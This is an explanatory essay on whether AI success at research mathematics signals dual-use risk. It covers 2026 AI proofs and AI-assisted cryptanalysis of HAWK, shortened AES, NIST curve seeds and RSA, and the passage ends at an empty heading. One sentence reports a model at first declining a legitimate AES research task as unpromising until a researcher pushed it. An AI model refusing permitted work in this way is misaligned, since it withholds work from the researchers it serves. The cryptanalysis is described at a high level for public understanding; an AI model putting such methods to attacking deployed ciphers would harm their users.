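# AI Systems for Mathematics as a Dual-Use Concern: Whether Skill at Proofs Signals Danger in Cybersecurity, Biology and Chemistry

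## How AI mathematics became a security question

Knowledge, a tool or an ability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, as nuclear physics and research on dangerous viruses can. In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, and some observers asked whether this skill is dual-use too. A new theorem about prime numbers hurts nobody, but they worried that a system able to match mathematicians at their own work might also be able to break into computers or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

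### How an AI system proves a theorem

A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, following patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. These steps, called the chain of thought, work like scratch paper, where the model can try an approach, run into a contradiction and start again. Developers charge by the token, so long chains cost more, but they also tend to give better answers on hard problems.

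Much of this skill comes from reinforcement learning (learning from reward) on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the cycle can run an enormous number of times. The method suits mathematics well, as it does programming, where a test can show whether code does its job. It suits laboratory biology much less, because an experiment may take days and its outcome may be hard to read.

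A program can check a numerical answer in an instant, but a fifty-page proof is harder to check. For this, mathematicians use proof assistants, software that checks every step of a formally written proof. One such assistant, Lean, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results already in the system, as the mathematician Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). Human mathematicians relied on Lean before AI companies did. Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof, and *Nature* reported their success in 2021, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

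With Lean, mathematicians don't need to trust the model that wrote a proof. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard has reduced the check to four questions, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the stated theorem, and does it rely on a bug in Lean's core?

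Specialised provers are AI systems that only find proofs. The online timeline kept by Lean FRO, the nonprofit behind Lean, includes two of them: the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aristotle, which the start-up Harmonic released in October 2025. A general-purpose model is trained on many kinds of task, and the same model that writes a proof can also write software or answer questions about chemistry. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because general models can be connected to tools for formal mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes one such system, Numina-Lean-Agent, in *Import AI 442* (Clark, 2026) and concludes that such add-ons often bring out far more ability in the models than people had suspected.

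Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies have come to see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. The security question is about general-purpose models, because a program that can output only Lean proofs cannot write an intrusion tool, however good its proofs are.

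### What the systems proved in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, wrote that the result would have merited a top journal if humans had found it, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to that standard.

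Ten more results followed on 1 August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited them to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model at the time. The company said the problems had been open for at least a decade, with no progress on the main result in that time. Humans turned the model's arguments into 249 pages of manuscripts with the model's help. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) noted that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

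The most celebrated of the ten results concerns groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. A group is sofic if, loosely, shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Every group examined since Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999 had turned out to be sofic, but Astra constructed one that is not. Astra also disproved Alain Connes's 1980 conjecture that a certain algebraic object uniquely identifies each group in one rigid class, by finding infinitely many different groups that share the same object. Another result tightened the limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Another concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a regular, many-dimensional grid that is nearest to a given target. Astra showed that even a rough approximation is hard to compute, which bears on the encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum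 computers. The remaining six deal with error-correcting codes, how much computation a function called the permanent requires, games between players who share quantum particles, Eugène Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of convex shapes, and two topics in the study of networks.

Mathematicians agreed that the achievement was large but argued over how original it was. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems and had called an earlier OpenAI boast about them a dramatic misrepresentation, described the Astra results as "big news" and ranked them above the May result. But OpenAI dropped its phrase about a decade without progress. Specialists explained in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the ball-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper, and that the key step in the work on groups combines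 ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. In the later version of its text, copied on the website Human Progress, OpenAI claimed only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most excited by the bound on the permanent. A commenter on his post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, objected that the proof merely applies a method from the 1980s. Aaronson replied by asking why, if it was so easy, nobody had managed it for decades on such a famous problem.

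Reports also disagree about the price. Willison's blog note *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's post, gives a little under $2,000 per problem, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) gives about $2,000. But OpenAI gave roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time. That is about $200 for each of the ten problems. The figure probably excludes failed attempts, since Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). It also excludes the cost of developing Astra.

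Astra was not the only model with this ability. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to the company's Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet connection. Mowshowitz reports that he had solutions to five within a day, but cautions that it is easier to point a model at a problem once another model has shown that the problem can be solved.

In September OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Alpöge published a proof that he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking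 programs. Williams (2026) recounts this half-year in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and recalls that forecasters with strong records had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be resolved before the end of the year.

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, according to reporting that Torres summarises. "AI proved it" can therefore mean that a model worked alone or that an expert steered it for a long time, and the difference matters when judging the model's own ability from the result.

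### From theorems to security

Six days after the ten results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the same model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the highest on OpenAI's scale. The August announcement relies on tests of coding and hacking and on expert judgement, and does not mention mathematics. Others linked the two abilities. SiliconANGLE's report on the hacking risk introduced Astra as the model that had solved ten long-running mathematical problems. The writer Nabeel Qureshi, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had already put "math and cyber" side by side as "existence proofs for superhuman intelligence". The two abilities may have appeared in one model within a week because both come from the same general competence,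 or because OpenAI had trained the model hard on each.

The idea that skill at proofs predicts other skills is older than Astra. After AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* argued that getting a proof right resembles writing code well, and so expected the models of 2026 to program better. OpenAI made a hopeful version of the same inference when it announced the May result, saying that better mathematical reasoning would make AI a stronger research partner in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

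The Riemann hypothesis brought out the alarmed version. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove it, and the problem had stood as a symbol ever since. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company's revealing a vast stock of enriched uranium, Williams reports. Yudkowsky's comparison goes straight from the theorem to the danger. With the intermediate steps filled in, for the three fields where people most often fear misuse, the argument runs:

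1. Success in research-level mathematics shows strong general reasoning.
2. Strong general reasoning carries over to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
3. Ability at that level in those fields can enable grave harm.
4. Restrictions would avert enough of the harm to be worth their cost.

Therefore, AI systems that succeed at research-level mathematics warrant caution.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent (0.8 to the fourth power). That falls well short of proof, but it may be enough to justify precautions, since people insure against much less likely events when the loss would be severe. Even if a premise is false, the systems could still be dangerous. A developer can test a model for hacking ability directly, as OpenAI did, and find reason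 for caution without relying on evidence about its mathematical skill.

Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to explain the theorems by something narrower than general reasoning. One possible explanation is patience. The specialists who traced the sources of the August proofs found known ideas in new combinations, and Scientific American attributed the success to a superhuman willingness to try combining them, not to a profound leap. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published on Schneier on Security the same month, argued that the models remain "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and that the results show their limits as well as their powers. Another possible explanation is selection, since the public sees the problems the models solved and seldom hears about the rest. Anyone who rejects the premise must also account for the breadth of the successes.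 Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, proved a weaker form of the theorem on quantum games in 2016 and had meant to return to the stronger one. According to Yuen, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces, Astra's proof begins where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method.

Premise 2 fails if the reasoning is real but doesn't transfer far beyond mathematics. Williams describes such a world, in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A sceptic who holds this view must either attribute Astra's hacking ability to something else, such as its training on code, or accept that the reasoning transfers to cybersecurity but deny that it transfers to biology and chemistry. The second position is coherent, because breaking into a computer resembles programming far more than growing a virus does. But anyone who also accepts OpenAI's hopeful version,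 in which mathematical reasoning will speed up medicine, needs to explain why it would not speed up the making of a weapon.

Someone can grant all of that and deny premise 3, arguing that something other than expertise holds attackers back. Attackers may lack materials, the wish to cause mass harm, or tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In cybersecurity, those who deny the premise usually argue instead that the same ability lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. OpenAI expressed hope for this in its August announcement. This argument depends on defenders getting the tools in time and acting on what they find.

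People who think the danger is entirely real can still reject Premise 4, but they have to argue that restrictions would have gaps, come too late or sacrifice too much. Alpöge's experiment supports their case, since a rival company's model could reproduce half of the August results within a day, and Mowshowitz expected several developers to have models as good as Astra before long. The value of the work that restrictions would slow also supports it. In its post on the ten results, OpenAI called widespread access "fundamental" to supporting scientists and mathematicians, and within a week it had paused some of its own work on Astra until security improved. Rejecting the premise outright means rejecting every measure that might count as caution, including extra testing before release, which is far less of a burden than withholding a model.

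## What makes mathematics dual-use: results, tools and general ability

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy took comfort in believing that real mathematics, by which he meant the deep and beautiful kind, has no use in war. He granted that duller mathematics helped people aim guns and design aircraft, but nobody had found a military use for number theory, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would for many years.

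In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy, judging by the uses known at the time, wrote that number theory had no military use and was unlikely to have one for many years. He was right for about three decades. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, a cipher built from prime numbers. Clifford Cocks had found much the same method in secret at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in 1973. Armies and spies had long cared about ciphers, and the US government for a time classed strong encryption as a munition. Ciphers based on number theory now help protect bank transfers, software updates and military messages, and anyone who could break those ciphers could read or forge what they protect.

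### What counts as dual-use

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms control and export control still use the term for technology with both civilian and military uses. A broader sense, for which the paper cites a 2010 article by John Forge, covers any technology with a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary one that its developers did not intend.

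Neither sense fits mathematics well. The military one leaves out a criminal who forges a bank's digital signature. The broader one depends on the developers' intent, which has no effect on how well a factoring program works for a spy. A simpler test is whether a result, tool or ability can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends.

To be useful, the term "dual-use" should apply only to things that make a real difference to a serious harm. Almost anything can be misused. Boulanin and colleagues mention Toyota, whose pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist organisation ISIS. If that made pick-up trucks dual-use, the term would cover most of what factories produce. ISIS could have driven another make of truck, but a spy with an archive of well-encrypted messages has few substitutes for a way of breaking the cipher.

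"General-purpose" describes how many kinds of task a thing can do. A factoring algorithm does a single job and is dual-use all the same, while a spreadsheet is about as general as software gets and adds little to anyone's power to do serious harm. "Dual-use research of concern" is an administrative category that the US government adopted in 2012. It covers research in the life sciences that one could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Projects in the category get extra oversight. A theorem that broke every bank's cipher would fall outside it, because the theorem isn't biology. ("Dual-use foundation model" is a separate legal term, for certain large AI models.)

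In mathematics, "dual-use" can describe a result, a tool that produces results, or the general ability behind the tool. A result is information that anyone can copy, so it can't be withdrawn once it is released. A tool, such as a factoring program or a specialised prover, takes computers and some skill to run, and its owner can decide who runs it. A general ability, such as a reasoning model's, can produce new results and tools in fields its developers never considered. We can infer little about one of these from evidence about another. A model that proves a harmless theorem may also be able to break a cipher, and a mathematician could prove a dangerous theorem without knowing how to program.

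For results, cryptography is the natural test, because there a piece of mathematics can itself be the attack.

### Why a cipher needs a hard problem

It is easy to multiply 53 by 61 and get 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some trial and error, and the difference in difficulty grows with the size of the numbers. A typical RSA key contains a 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits) that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can multiply the primes in far less than a second, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers recover them from the product in any useful time. The key's owner publishes the product so that other people can encrypt messages to her. She keeps the primes secret and uses them to decrypt the messages.

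Ciphers with one public key and one private key all need a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, plus a "trapdoor" that lets the holder of a secret reverse it. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that people have found only a handful of mathematical objects that qualify. Nobody has proved that any of them is hard to reverse, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open Millennium Prize Problem. The evidence for hardness is that clever people have looked for fast methods and failed, but Green thinks too few have tried, even for RSA, for anyone to be certain.

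Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, depend less on elegant structure. The standard cipher, AES, scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. Its design is deliberately messy, and Green doubts that a large amount of extra intelligence will break it without entirely new techniques.

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits. Breaking a cipher with 64 bits of security takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, and each further bit doubles that number. An attacker can use mathematics to find a method with fewer steps, or engineering to run each step faster. Defenders can plan for faster steps by choosing longer keys, but if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, every program that relies on it becomes insecure at once, even if its code has no bugs.

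### What did the work in four AI results

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which confirms who sent a message. It was a candidate in a competition that NIST, the US standards institute, runs to choose signatures that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. It had come through two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

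HAWK depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry in a lattice would make an attack on the scheme possible, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Two copies of the model worked on the question. One dropped the idea as infeasible, but the other found a way to exploit it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the model on keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

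The attack roughly halves the effective length of the key. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK now takes 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys still can't be broken in practice, and HAWK's designers could restore its strength by doubling the key, but the scheme would lose most of the efficiency that made it attractive. Green, in Cryptography Engineering, thought the attack had very likely ended HAWK's chance of becoming a standard. He also pointed out that it required only a more thorough use of well-known tools, not fundamentally new mathematics. The symmetry was new, but people already knew where to look for it and why it would matter, so "search" describes the work best.

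The same model's work on AES came closer to a new idea but mattered less. Researchers routinely attack shortened versions of a cipher to learn how much security margin the full cipher has, and Mythos attacked a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. The best earlier attacks use an enormous lookup table of intermediate values, and at one stage the attacker must try 256 possibilities. The model devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256, so the attacker doesn't need to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the attack needs 200 to 800 times less work than the best earlier ones. It still takes 2⁸⁹ operations and the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ texts chosen by the attacker, so nobody could carry it out even against the shortened cipher.

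Mythos at first declined the task on the grounds that AES was too well studied to yield anything. A researcher typed a few lines telling it to aim higher, and three days later it produced the idea for the attack. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because its code recovers a key from a weakened test version of HAWK within hours.

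Anthropic reported preliminary attacks on other shortened ciphers as well, some of them with much larger gains than the one on AES:

| Scheme | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, smallest key | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts | Same number of texts, 200 to 800 times less work |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts, 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ texts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
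| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of texts, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical recovery of the full key |

None of these attacks applies to a cipher in the form that people use. Anthropic and academic partners also built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing models. According to a summary reproduced in Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), models found a previously unknown attack on the encryption scheme SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

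**The elliptic-curve seeds.** Elliptic curves supply another family of hard problems for public-key cryptography. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of curves that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had generated from unexplained starting numbers, or seeds. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen seeds that produced curves it could secretly break. The best story about the seeds' origin, retold in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that an NSA employee had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

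Claude looked instead at the software of the 1990s. InternetUA's *Claude розкрив таємницю АНБ за 30 хвилин* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how the model tried 34 combinations of random number generators and fragments of data. For one group of curves, it found that certain leading bits were always zero, which fitted a common generator with 31-bit output. For the harder cases, it used a known lattice algorithm to work back to the starting points. Somebody had seeded an ordinary generator from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The mathematics was old, so this too was search, helped by a good guess about how programmers worked at the time.

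The cryptographic engineer Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program to confirm the finding and explained why it counts against a backdoor. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the agency might have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves if it had about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or 2⁷⁰ choices. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶, so even if the agency could have picked any second and any of the first 16 suitable curves it produced, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices. Nobody has found a good explanation for why about half the seeds that pass every known test never appeared in the standard.

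This result endangers nobody, and it helped defenders by removing a suspicion about curves that much of the internet relies on. But the skill behind it is dual-use, because attackers also work back from a generator's output to its starting point to recover keys that careless software has made from predictable numbers.

The makers of the RSA cipher published a set of challenge numbers, each the product of two primes, for people to factor. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020 when Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Both men used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to run on otherwise idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored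 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

That is engineering. The method, the general number field sieve, dates from around 1990. Its running time for a large number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, the 896-bit number takes about 7 times the work of the 829-bit record. A 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times the work of the 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times. The ratios are rough, because the formula leaves out smaller terms, but they explain why the records worried owners of old keys and few others. Better software and more machines can overcome a factor of 30. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now attack 1,024-bit keys, while Ivezic judged 2,048-bit keys still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers,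 found two more ways to reduce the work of attacking 1,024-bit RSA, one for forging signatures and one for factoring keys. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

OpenAI's August result on the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target, is purely mathematical. It is a theorem, and there was no cipher to run it against. Aaronson describes it as "polynomial-factor hardness of approximation". The theorem shows that it is NP-hard even to find a point whose distance is at most n^c times the smallest possible, where n is the number of dimensions and c is some fixed positive constant. An efficient method that always found such a point could be turned into an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Earlier proofs covered only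 factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

The encryption schemes meant to replace RSA mostly depend on lattice problems. Proving a lattice problem NP-hard does not show that these schemes are safe, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. If P differs from NP, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, yet the instances that a cipher generates could all be easy. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman made the mistake of relying on NP-hardness in 1978, with a cipher based on the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Shamir broke it four years later, because its keys were disguised easy instances. RSA relies on factoring, which nobody has shown to be NP-hard, and it lasted decades longer than their cipher.

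Lattice cryptography has an unusual link between random and worst-case instances. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve certain random lattice problems could also find approximate solutions to the hardest instances of other lattice problems. But the guarantees that cryptographers derive from this line of work concern approximation factors of about n or more. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev later showed that approximating the closest vector problem to within a factor of about √n cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. OpenAI's theorem therefore does not cover the approximation factors on which the ciphers rely. It also doesn't break the ciphers, since it contains no method for finding the nearest point.

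### Faster algorithms and real keys

An attack algorithm can be as far from practical use as a proof of hardness. In November Anthropic shared results about the lattices used in NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For lattices with a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the running time is n raised to a power proportional to log n.

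Both standards use n = 256. The attack's exponent includes constants and grows with the number of components, so the attack takes far more than the alarmingly low 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps that an exponent of exactly log₂ 256 = 8 would give. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest keys in the standards with this attack, and previously known attacks need much less computation. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The panel expected improvements soon and could not tell whether they would ever matter at real key sizes. It advised people to keep switching to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old ones.

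A result in pure complexity theory has also been used in cryptanalysis. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer must take, in the worst case, to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In a footnote to the same assessment, CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation. These attacks run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster than exponential time.

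Until December, the AI results had endangered little that anyone still used, apart from old 1,024-bit RSA keys. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the affected systems. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses, which suggests that the affected systems use the older public-key methods those standards will replace.

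Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption and to build systems in which they can replace one cipher with another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

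Because the methods are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the models had a new idea or extended old ones. In August the essay in Schneier on Security sorted AI's mathematical successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and found no case in which a model had built a substantial new theory. The HAWK attack fits that description. This is little reassurance about security, because a clever combination of old tools can break a cipher as thoroughly as a new theory can. Originality matters more for predicting which schemes will be broken next. If models only recombine known ideas, the schemes most at risk are those that few experts have examined, and Anthropic believes many of those are in use.

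### Hard cases for the definition

A prover that can output only Lean proofs can still be dangerous in cryptography, because a proof can contain the attack. Suppose someone asks the prover to show that a bank's public number is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The most direct proof writes down the two numbers, which the bank keeps secret. Finding them is no easier in Lean than anywhere else, so a prover of ordinary ability would fail. A very strong one might succeed, or might prove that some explicit procedure recovers keys quickly, and anyone could then copy the procedure from the proof. Restricting the output to proofs therefore removes most of the danger in other fields, but the prover is still dual-use if it is good enough to find such numbers or procedures.

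Some proofs reveal less. Standard tests can show that a 2,048-bit number is composite without finding a factor. Similarly, a proof could show that a fast factoring method exists without showing what it is. If so, we would already have such a method, because in 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks their output. Since multiplication quickly checks a factorisation, Levin's procedure is as fast as the best factoring program, up to a constant multiple. But that constant roughly doubles with each bit in the program's length. Even for a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, the procedure would be slower by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

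Attackers would therefore get no usable method from the proof, but they would learn that one was worth looking for. Defenders would learn that they should change ciphers. Defenders gain more from this knowledge, because they can act on it immediately, while attackers still have to find the method. The December disclosures created nearly this situation, because they made the existence of the weaknesses public but kept the methods secret. However, changing ciphers protects only messages sent afterwards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature.

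Whether a published factoring algorithm is dual-use depends on who can run it and when. In 1994 Peter Shor published one that would be fast on a large quantum computer, but nobody had such a machine then, and nobody is known to have one now. The algorithm's main practical effect so far has been to start the search for ciphers that can withstand it. A method that could factor 2,048-bit numbers on today's ordinary computers would be dual-use in the full sense, because number theorists would value it and criminals could use it to forge the signatures that computers rely on to recognise genuine software updates.

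A result is dangerous if it makes an attack practical at the key sizes people use before they have had time to move to a safer alternative. The same theorem can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on when it is found. The attack on HAWK was almost entirely beneficial because it came before anyone had adopted the scheme. If it had come after ten years of use, it could have been an emergency.

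### Proof as a defence

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and the people who directed it were not specialists in the ciphers it attacked. To find HAWK's symmetry, it relied largely on the ability to follow long chains of exact reasoning and check each step. Programmers need the same ability to prove that software is free of certain flaws.

The technique is called formal verification. Its users write a specification, an exact description of what a program should do, and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A proof assistant checks the proof, as it would a theorem in number theory. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of inputs and can miss the one that an attacker will choose. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code, the proof ran to some 200,000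 lines, and the work took around 20 person-years. The labor required has confined full verification to small and critical pieces of software. A model that can write a Lean proof of 17 million lines, as Claude did for the Riemann hypothesis, might make it practical for much more.

Cryptography has been an early user of verified code. Valsorda lists verified code for the arithmetic beneath elliptic curves among the improvements that restored his confidence in the NIST curves. Before Mythos attacked any algorithm, it had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, which Anthropic traced to mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. A proof that the code matches the algorithm rules out this common type of mistake.

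Protocols, the sequences of messages by which computers identify each other and agree on keys, benefit in the same way. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published one in 1978. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe noticed that a dishonest participant could use it to impersonate somebody else, even though it was only a few messages long and experts had studied it for years. He then used an automatic checker to examine a repaired version.

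A proof that a program is correct covers only what its specification mentions. If the specification leaves out how long a calculation takes, an attacker may still be able to infer a key from the timing. Proofs that a scheme is secure also assume that some problem is hard. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a proof assistant cannot supply the missing proofs. For example, someone who found a fast way to factor large numbers could break RSA even if programmers had verified every line of the code.

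## Whether skill in mathematics predicts skill in other fields

The attacks on HAWK and AES came from a model that was good at both mathematics and codebreaking, but one model is weak evidence about others. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for caution are that success in mathematics reflects general reasoning, and that general reasoning carries over to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If both are true, models that do well in mathematics should usually do well in those fields too. Anyone with enough test scores can check this prediction.

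### From a table of scores to a common factor

A correlation measures how closely models' scores on two benchmarks, or standard tests, rise and fall together. To calculate it, researchers convert each score into the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below that test's average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They then multiply each model's two converted scores and average the products. The result is 1 if each model's two converted scores are equal, 0 if the scores on the two tests have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if each model's converted scores are the same size but opposite in sign. A rank correlation uses only the models' order on each test, so it is less distorted when scores bunch near the top.

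In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not their number. A model that could do a thousand things would be evidence of a general factor only if the models that were better at one were also better at the rest.

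Researchers usually look for such a factor with principal component analysis. This method gives each test a weight, adds up each model's weighted scores, and chooses the weights that make the totals vary as much as possible between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation.) These totals are the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

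Researchers report what share of the table's total variance, or variation, the first component captures. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

In principal component analysis, the main dimension would explain about 8 per cent of the variance in twelve unrelated tests and 72.5 per cent in twelve tests that all correlate at 0.7. The variance explained therefore largely reflects the average correlation between tests. Factor analysis, a related method, uses only the variation that the tests share, and its main dimension is called the common factor. Neither method can identify what the main dimension represents, which could be reasoning ability, the size of the model or the developer's budget.

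### One large dimension and a smaller one

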